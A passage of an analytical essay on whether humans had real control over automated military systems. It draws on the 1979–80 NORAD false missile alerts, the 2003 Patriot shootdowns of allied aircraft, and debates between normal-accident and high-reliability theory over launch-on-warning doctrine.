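A longer failure followed six days later. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the events from declassified papers in a 2023 article on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Many of the times come from a NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). Hart and Goldwater put the start about a minute later. All times are Eastern Daylight Time.

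| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles that pose no threat, then clears within seconds. |
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, eighteen seconds later, 200. |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sounds the alarm. Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports all clear, with no detection by any sensor. |
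| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared. SAC issues a new order, probably the one telling crews to shut down the engines but stay aboard. |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
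| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack. |
| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown after Carter had read it. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

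The false numbers appeared in filler messages that NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines to the other posts were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the multiplexer, the device that put the computer's results into message form, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so that 000 could become 002 and then 200. Which post received the false figures also varied at random. NORAD's own screen took its data by another route and never showed them.

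Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain every false missile count. The counts of 9,000 on 28 May and six at the Pentagon on 6 June contain no twos. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, faulted NORAD's software as well as the chip. The software did not adequately check outgoing warnings, so a single bad part could send a false attack warning to a command post.

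Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that they had disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the posts were receiving different figures. The last two signs were partly luck, since a fault that sent every post the same steadily rising count would have produced neither. The officers would then have had to rely on the sensor check, as they largely did in November.

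That check was limited because NORAD had no display of its own outgoing messages. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first false display, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch. Podvig finds no other account that mentions this call. If SAC did call, NORAD's officers could describe what the sensors showed and deny the attack at once, but they could not see what SAC was looking at, and they could not find or stop the source of the false warning.

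### The repeat on 6 June

To find the fault, NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration. It had also installed a program that was supposed to catch the error. On the afternoon of 6 June the false data returned, and the program failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the alternate post's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six.

SAC sounded its alarm again after two minutes, and crews again started their engines. The Pentagon convened a display conference in the same minute. NORAD gave its formal "no" about a minute and a half later, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false display. The false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC waited three more minutes before standing its crews down, seventeen minutes after the start.

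The GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but documents from the time contradict it. NORAD's chronology lists only a display conference. In a White House memo written the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom wrote that officers had kept the alert below the level of a threat assessment.

Official accounts also differ on whether NORAD ever reproduced the fault. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD's attempt to reproduce it succeeded on 6 June. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts may have failed after the first succeeded. An intermittent fault could behave that way, but Podvig leaves open whether the 6 June failure resulted from NORAD's efforts or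 from chance. Four laboratories and companies examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. Ford Aerospace, one of the four, still concluded that the chip caused the fault.

The disagreement affects how to judge SAC's second alarm. NORAD's chronology indicates that NORAD was in touch with all users of the warning data after the first failure. If SAC knew that NORAD was trying to recreate a false attack that afternoon, its controller had an unusually good reason to doubt the display, yet crews still started their engines.

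### Why the alert outlasted the disbelief

Brown says the right people recognised both June alerts as false within two or three minutes. On 3 June, SAC ended its alert thirty-three minutes after the first false display. Podvig argues that if everyone disbelieved the display, there was no need for a display conference on either day, and he sees no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference on 3 June.

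Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous. NORAD had assessed the information as false nine minutes earlier, and calling the conference caused an aircraft to take off. In his view, the officers were following checklists that had no entry for a display they distrusted but could not explain. The false numbers kept coming back, and each return seems to have counted as a new sign of attack because the procedure had no step for discarding the source.

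Hart and Goldwater had doubts of their own. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the posts had decided the data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They did not settle how much officers should rely on checklists and how much on judgement. Podvig replies that officers taught to expect an attacker to use false data in this way will find it harder to dismiss any warning.

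SAC's controller may have sounded the alarm without ever believing the display, because his instructions were to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The controller could sound the alarm without permission but had little freedom to withhold it. Nobody sounded it on 28 May, which Brown attributed to how briefly the display lasted.

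Brown's defence of the rule is a good one. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By the time of the false alerts, satellites and radars could give enough warning for bombers to wait on the ground, which was safer, but only if crews responded to every warning, however unlikely. The rule protected the bombers while other people worked out whether the attack was real, since a crew that waited for certainty might lose its aircraft on the runway. If the warning was false, the crew could switch off its engines, as crews often did in training. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the step was prudent, and stressed that sending the bombers to attack would have needed many more decisions by civilian and military leaders.

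The defence is less convincing for what happened later on 3 June. Pacific Command's aircraft took off eleven minutes after NORAD assessed the warning as false, and it stayed in the air for several hours. On 6 June, SAC kept its crews in their aircraft for thirteen minutes after the display conference ended, apparently waiting for the last false numbers to disappear. Podvig accepts that the alarm was arguably reversible and did not threaten anyone on its own, but he finds that delay hard to justify.

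A reversible step can also alarm another country. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, raise their own alert level and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Scott Sagan and Bruce Blair, two critics of the official account, see the danger more in the organisation and its war plans than in the judgement of the officers on duty.

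Brown was less confident in private than in his assurances. On 7 June he told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still trusted the people. The evidence supports that trust on the most important point, because officers correctly judged that no attack was under way and nobody moved towards a launch. The alerts themselves support it less, because they began before anyone had judged the warning and continued after officers had rejected it.

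### Which conditions held at each level

The five conditions for practical control were unevenly spread among the command posts on 3 June.

| Level | Independent information | Time | Skill | Authority to refuse | Means to stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's duty controller | Yes, direct sensor data | About two minutes before the alarm | Mostly | Very little over the first alarm | Yes, crews could shut down engines |
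| The Pentagon's duty officer | Yes, direct sensor data | Yes | Mostly | Apparently yes | In part: the watch officer held one aircraft, but another took off |
| NORAD | Yes on the sensors, no on its outgoing messages | Yes | Yes | Yes, it could declare the warning false | In part: it could end the conference but not the false messages |
| The president | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

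The controller had only nominal control over the first alarm because he was not free to reject it. He had information that contradicted the display, but his orders left him little power to act on it. Officers at the Pentagon recognised the error quickly but then had no prepared way to close the incident.

NORAD had been in a worse position on 9 November, when its own main display showed the false attack. Its officers had to use the satellites and radars to show that the display was wrong, and they began doing so in about a minute.

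The president's row is empty because no alert in 1979 or 1980 reached a missile attack conference. Brown's claim that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action therefore includes a stage that these events did not test. The officers below the president did well when the sensors showed no attack and, in June, when the numbers were implausible. A president would have joined a conference only if those officers had failed to dismiss the warning, and would have had less time than they did.

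### The repairs

The first fix, made after 3 June, was to keep a secure telephone line open between the command posts at all times, so that an officer who saw missiles on a screen could immediately ask the others whether they saw them too. After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and lost some of its more detailed displays as a result.

NORAD then made more lasting changes. It added a display of its outgoing messages and programs that checked whether each message matched the data behind it. It replaced the filler messages with ordinary test messages that had no space for a number of missiles. According to the GAO, the commander of NORAD now had to release every outgoing warning, so a fault in the transmitting equipment could no longer send one by itself. A separate $16 million test facility kept simulated attacks off the live computers.

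SAC's instructions changed too. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to Budura's chronology, SAC was not to change its posture until either NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct data had arrived from the satellites or Pave Paws. The controllers had been able to make this comparison on 3 June, but the new instructions also gave them the authority to wait for its result.

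Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who would respond to it, because the two tasks call for different judgements under extreme pressure. Merging them under SAC would have simplified management but removed an outside opinion.

Some of the new rules are still secret. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report by Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen, records a conference call on 13 June to make sure every command understood the interim procedures. The version declassified in January 2025 omits what the commanders were told. Brown warned Carter in July that an unrelated fault might produce another false alert, and that the country would have to keep relying on the people who read the displays. The new check also delays SAC's duty officer, and the bombers may have only a few minutes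 to escape a missile from a nearby submarine.

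## The view that operators' control was nominal: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In both cases, people had the formal power to prevent the launch or stop the missile in flight. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argues that this power meant little because the crews had neither the information nor the training to tell when the computer was wrong. The officers who dismissed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could look at what the satellites and radars had detected, whereas a Patriot crew had only its own radar, a label on a screen and often a poor radio link.

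In 2004, Hawley led an Army Research Laboratory team that examined the shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, had asked for the study. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's advisory body, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. Bode and Watts later drew on both studies to argue that human control over air defence has become largely meaningless.

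Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. According to the Board, its job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range rockets that Iraq could fire at troops and bases. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Nobody at a Patriot console decided to shoot at an aircraft, because in both cases the screen showed the target as a missile.

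### The Tornado, 22 March

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was slightly below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

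Both the Tornado and the battery had problems with IFF. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The British board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

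Investigators disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time available and the time the crew used. The crew might have been able to make a radio call in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

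The British summary does not name the engagement mode, but it says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the launch. Bode and Watts cite a description of that person as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The Register (2004) quoted a criticism of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The British board called the crew fully trained but criticised the content of their training. American investigators concluded that the crew had acted within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

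### The F-16, 25 March

Three days later, by Bode and Watts's dating, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. After receiving a warning that a radar had targeted him, the pilot fired on the battery, which, according to the Defense Science Board, he mistook for an enemy missile site. Bode and Watts write that he destroyed the battery, but the Board does not report this.

Neither account gives the computer's label for the F-16, the battery's mode, the IFF exchange or the time available, and neither describes anyone at the battery consenting to a launch. A radar lock alone does not prove that the crew meant to fire. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* called the next shootdown the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, a count that apparently includes the F-16. The Board describes the F-16 incident as the pilot's mistake about the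 battery. Both descriptions may be right, because the pilot had much the same problem as the Patriot crews. He knew a radar was tracking him but misjudged whose it was.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. Some units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could then track and select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

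The next shootdown happened under this arrangement on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, according to UPI (2003). In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so returning a launcher to ready made it fire. Hawley thinks that the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on White's aircraft.

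*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes a different account, released by Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which marked it as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command post ordered two missiles fired.

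The two accounts partly overlap, because an order to bring launchers to ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and a short official summary might describe it as one. But in Central Command's version an officer chose to launch, while in Hawley's nobody knowingly did. The accounts also differ on whether the radar mislabelled a real aircraft or showed a missile where nothing was flying. If interference created the track, it may have affected both batteries, and the second report would then have been a repeat of the first error, not an independent check.

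Neither account mentions an IFF challenge or how many seconds the director had. A ballistic missile carries no transponder, so a missing reply would not have cast doubt on the label anyway.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and did not. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, so the Army may never have issued the reprimand. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not say which. That finding counts against Hawley's claim that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, though how much depends on which procedures they broke.

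### How an aircraft can match a missile's profile

Patriot's computer labels each track by comparing its flight path and other signs with stored profiles. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the radar it is attacking. A jet landing near a battery may also descend towards the radar, so the two can look alike for part of the jet's approach. The Tornado matched the anti-radiation missile profile as it began its descent.

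The profile was broad because it drew on many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But Bode and Watts point out that with a narrower profile, the computer might miss a real missile that flew a little slower than expected or came from a different angle. Programmers have to weigh the risk of missing a missile against the risk of mistaking an aircraft for one, long before any particular aircraft appears.

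The F/A-18's label is harder to explain, because a ballistic missile flies much faster than a fighter. Central Command's summary gave no explanation. In Hawley's account, the computer never misclassified the fighter as a missile, because the false track was separate from the aircraft. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who spent time with Patriot batteries during the war and described both kinds of error: friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles, and missiles that did not exist.

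### Why the batteries could not check

The crew that shot down the Tornado could not easily check with anyone else. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery worked without direct links to its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

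Planners could also have reduced the risk beforehand. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions or range. The aircrew could not use the separate procedure for aircraft with broken IFF because they did not know that theirs had failed.

The Defense Science Board found a more general problem than one battery's missing equipment. The links between Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft were poor, and the systems could not reliably match one radar's track with another's, although people tended to assume that they routinely shared what they detected. Without that matching, a second radar picture may confuse a crew, because they cannot tell whether the friendly aircraft on one screen is the same object as the apparent missile on the other. The Board concluded that a Patriot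 battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion.

### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces, accounted for 18 per cent of engagements, a rate that Hawley calls unacceptable. The figure is imprecise because there were so few engagements, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent.

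Patriot shot down two aircraft in some 41,000 coalition flights, so the risk to pilots on any one flight was very small. But friendly flights outnumbered the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small error rate could make it mistake more friendly aircraft for missiles than it engaged real missiles.

The Board's counts allow a rough calculation. If M is the number of real missiles, N the number of times a radar observes a friendly aircraft, and f the chance of mislabelling it as a missile each time, then:

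share of missile labels that are right = M/(M + N × f)

This assumes that the computer recognises every real missile. The error rates below are illustrative.

| Friendly observations | Error rate | False missiles | Real missiles | Missile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
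| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |

The first two rows count each flight once. The other two use a million observations, because several batteries could see the same flight and the Board thought the number of possible observations was in the millions. In the second row, the computer handles friendly aircraft correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, but more than four in five of its missile labels are wrong. An operator who knows only the 99.9 per cent figure has good reason to trust the computer, but will usually be wrong to believe it when it labels something a missile.

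The same software could be reliable in a war with more missiles. With 900 incoming missiles and the same 41 errors, about 96 per cent of its missile labels would be right. The Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine missiles in thirty days.

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, but real errors cluster in particular circumstances, such as when an aircraft with a broken transponder descends towards a battery. It also counts labels rather than launches. If false missile labels were as common as the reporter's description suggests, crews, or the rules they followed, stopped most of them from leading to a launch. That would be evidence that people had some practical control, but judging how much would require a count of the labels that crews rejected.

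### Why the crews trusted the computer

Vane had asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer begins with the design, in which engineers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out exactly what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes mislabelled tracks. Later software did not fully correct the problem, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Everyone assumed, without testing it, that operators would catch the mistakes.

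Patriot's apparent success against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 then made the Army overconfident. The record is in dispute. Bode and Watts contrast official claims that Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel with a congressional report that put the figure below 9 per cent. Hawley writes that Patriot's culture came to emphasise reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The Army cut training and put less experienced people on the crews. Many users believed that the computer would never confuse an aircraft with a missile.

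The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Practising one sequence repeatedly makes a crew faster but does not prepare them for cases where it is wrong. This training resulted in automation bias, which psychologists had also measured in students and airline pilots.

Hawley has a stake in this explanation. He had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, and by his account a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. Bode and Watts take much of their evidence on training from him. However, he had access to the classified inquiries, and other investigators found similar faults. The British board said that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.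 The Defense Science Board probably reached its conclusions separately, since its list of briefings does not include the Army Research Laboratory.

These critics disagree about whether better preparation would give crews practical control. The Board thought the solution was more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training. Hawley also wants greater expertise, but he writes that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is in many respects unreasonable. Bode and Watts agree that training is necessary but say it cannot solve the problem. The Board's view implies that the Army prepared its crews badly for a job people can do, whereas Hawley's doubts suggest that even a well-trained crew might have made the same mistakes.

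Hawley, like Bode and Watts, also makes a weaker legal point. All three treat Patriot as subject to an American law from the 1980s that requires an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences fire. The text that Hawley quotes covers strategic defences against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, the early part of their flight. Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, so the law does not obviously apply.

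### Recommendations and repairs

In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended redesigning the division of work so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire, and re-examining how much expertise crews needed. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, and wanted training to include confusing situations with surprises. It urged the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, to connect air-defence systems better, and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft. British commanders wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and wanted the Tornado to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

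As a first response to White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. From then on they needed specific permission for every engagement, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. He thought the rule had in effect taken Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested in that war.

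Later, more precise changes included a control setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as requiring an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as leaving launchers on standby, and it prevents a repeat of the tactical director's accidental launch, because readying the launchers no longer fires them.

The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van to a larger coordination centre at the battalion, where a team would have more information. Hawley, who observed a 2006 test of the new arrangement and software, reports that the crews completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

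Training improved only in part. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built around difficult cases and expert instructors, with good results. Units could now get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. By 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing was warning that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

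In his 2017 account, Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the computer is not always right. By then, instructors were using cases like those of 2003 and teaching operators how to question the computer's labels. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire also still occurs. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

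### The argument for firing quickly

Critics of the nominal-control view can point to Patriot's record against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", counting eight intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success. No attacking missile killed anyone or caused damage. The missiles were hard to intercept because they had a short range and the coalition wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons. A single missile landing on a crowded base could have killed more people than the two shootdowns did.

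People could therefore die if operators took longer to approve an engagement. Hawley, who accepts automation against ballistic missiles, also warns that operators who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed in a large attack. In Iraq, though, nine engagements in thirty days did not overwhelm the operators. The Board wanted to give operators more control over major actions but did not propose returning to manual operation.

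A compromise that let the computer fire at ballistic missiles but required an operator's consent for everything else would not have saved White. Which rule applied would have depended on the computer's label, and the missile that hit his aircraft was fired at what the screen showed as a ballistic missile. A safer rule would require evidence independent of that label, such as a report of a launch from a satellite or a different kind of radar.

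Much of the material needed to weigh these risks remains secret. The Board published only a summary, and its full report is classified, as are the inquiry reports that Hawley quotes. Central Command's public summary on the F/A-18 shootdown does not explain the misidentification or the breach of procedure.

### Which conditions failed

The results for the five conditions for practical control are mixed. This table omits the F-16 case because accounts of it contain too little about what the battery's crew knew or did.

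| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Failed: no IFF reply, missing codes, poor links | Probably failed: a second battery agreed, but may have repeated the same error |
| Time | Disputed: about a minute, or under ten seconds | Unclear |
| Skill | Failed in part: little training on false alarms | Failed in Hawley's account: the director did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" |
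| Authority to refuse | Present on paper: the rules allowed firing, but training favoured it | Present: the command post could withhold the order |
| Means to stop or reverse | Present, but nothing prompted the crew to use it | Present: the Army's board said that the director should have used it |

In both cases the crews had the authority to refuse, so an official could truthfully say that people were in control, but the crews mostly lacked a reason to use that authority. The table supports Hawley's view most strongly on information and skill, and less strongly on time. If the British figure is right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited for part of a minute and watched the label change, but only by ignoring their training while a missile appeared to be coming at them.

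## The view that control lay in doctrine and organisation, not with the operator

Some scholars think the rules and organisation around operators matter more than the operators themselves, even though much depended on what a few people at consoles knew and did in the American false alerts and the Patriot shootdowns. Engineers determine how fast one fault can lead to another, and war planners determine what can follow from a warning. If leaders may launch on a warning alone, officers have to catch every false one. An officer's mistake is much less likely to be fatal if leaders must wait for a nuclear explosion before launching.

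### Accidents that come from the system

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, set out the theory behind this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts that seem separate affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, and people have little chance to pause or improvise. Complexity allows small failures to combine, and tight coupling allows them to spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the system's structure, even if it rarely happens.

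Perrow thought such systems were also hard to manage, because operators facing a puzzling fault need freedom to investigate, but a fast process needs strict procedures set in advance. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can fail. The false missile counts of June 1980, for example, appeared in messages that NORAD sent only to check that its lines were working.

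Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive, he treats the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents and as symptoms of deeper faults in the command system. He argues that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He also thinks that in a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had tested missiles at the same time, nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse.

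Nobody can test that last claim. Officers handled a real Soviet missile exercise calmly in March 1980, but their displays were working properly that night.

### The case for reliable organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached more hopeful conclusions from studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that an organisation can run dangerous technology with very few accidents, a view known as high-reliability theory. To do so, it needs backup equipment and staff, constant training, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. Harold Brown's trust in "human safeguards" during the false alerts rested on similar reasoning.

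The absence of an accidental nuclear launch does not settle the argument. If the yearly chance of one is a constant p, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 65 years, roughly the period in which intercontinental missiles have been on alert, a yearly risk of 4.5 per cent would still leave a 5 per cent chance of no accidental launch. The record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk of one in a million, but it does not firmly exclude a risk of several per cent.

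Near misses are a better test of the two theories. High-reliability theory predicts that repairs will hold, backups will catch errors, and staff will report mistakes openly. Perrow and Sagan expect new faults to keep appearing in unexpected combinations, some of them caused by safety measures, and expect organisations to explain them away.

The American record partly supports each side. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a different fault caused another alert only seven months after November 1979. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of American nuclear policy, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures after 1980 had not led to alert measures. The repairs may not have prevented faults, but they seem to have limited the consequences.

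Soviet cases are just as mixed. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty missile command centres a false order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others all recognised the mistake. High-reliability theorists could point to the centres that recognised it, and Perrow's followers to the single fault that reached every centre at once.

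In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program on the live computer to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. This raised a false alarm of a missile attack from China, which reached the General Staff, the central command of the Soviet armed forces. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The next year, a computer treated an American missile's path, stored as calibration data, as a real attack. Podvig writes that secrecy makes it impossible to know whether Soviet organisations learned from such events. Neither case triggered the retaliatory launch procedure, though, to which he attributes much of the safety.

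### How launch on warning entered American plans

American officials discussed firing missiles on warning from the late 1950s, and many disliked the idea. In documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), government analysts noted that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled, and judged it "essential" to avoid launching on a false warning. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command judged that firing on warning was the best military response to one kind of submarine attack, but politically unacceptable.

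Better sensors made the idea more practical. By the 1970s satellites could give nearly 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet land-based missile attack, compared with about 15 minutes from the older northern radars. A 1975 study by RAND, an American research institute, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. With satellites, that left about 23 minutes to detect the attack, discuss it and decide, compared with about eight with the radars alone. The president would get only part of that time, which Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, put at three to seven minutes.

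In the late 1970s the Carter administration added a launch-under-attack option to the nuclear war plan. Despite the name, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it the same way as launch on warning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown supported the option as a deterrent, since Soviet planners could no longer count on destroying American missiles in their silos. William Odom, the White House military assistant, wanted to cancel it. He wrote in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough", and that the American missiles would be aimed at silos the Soviet Union had already emptied.

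President Ronald Reagan kept the option to launch on warning. His directive on nuclear planning stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do. Later presidents criticised the quick-reaction posture but did not end it. An American president may therefore launch on warning but does not have to.

Blair argues that the option still weakened an important safeguard. Commanders had previously looked for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already struck. Once the plan included a prompt launch, everyone involved had a reason to prepare for a decision within minutes. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, before the option formally entered the plan. His experience suggests that training and habit can change before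 written policy does, though it does not show what a president would have decided.

Supporters of the option relied on the use of two kinds of sensor. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, called the probability of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal". If the false alarms are independent, they have a point:

expected coincidences per year = r₁ × r₂ × (t₁ + t₂)

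Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly numbers of false alarms from each system, and t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of those alarms in years. If each system gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, the alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. Perrow objects that the false alarms may not be independent, for instance when both systems report through the same computer.

### What a warning could set off in the Soviet Union

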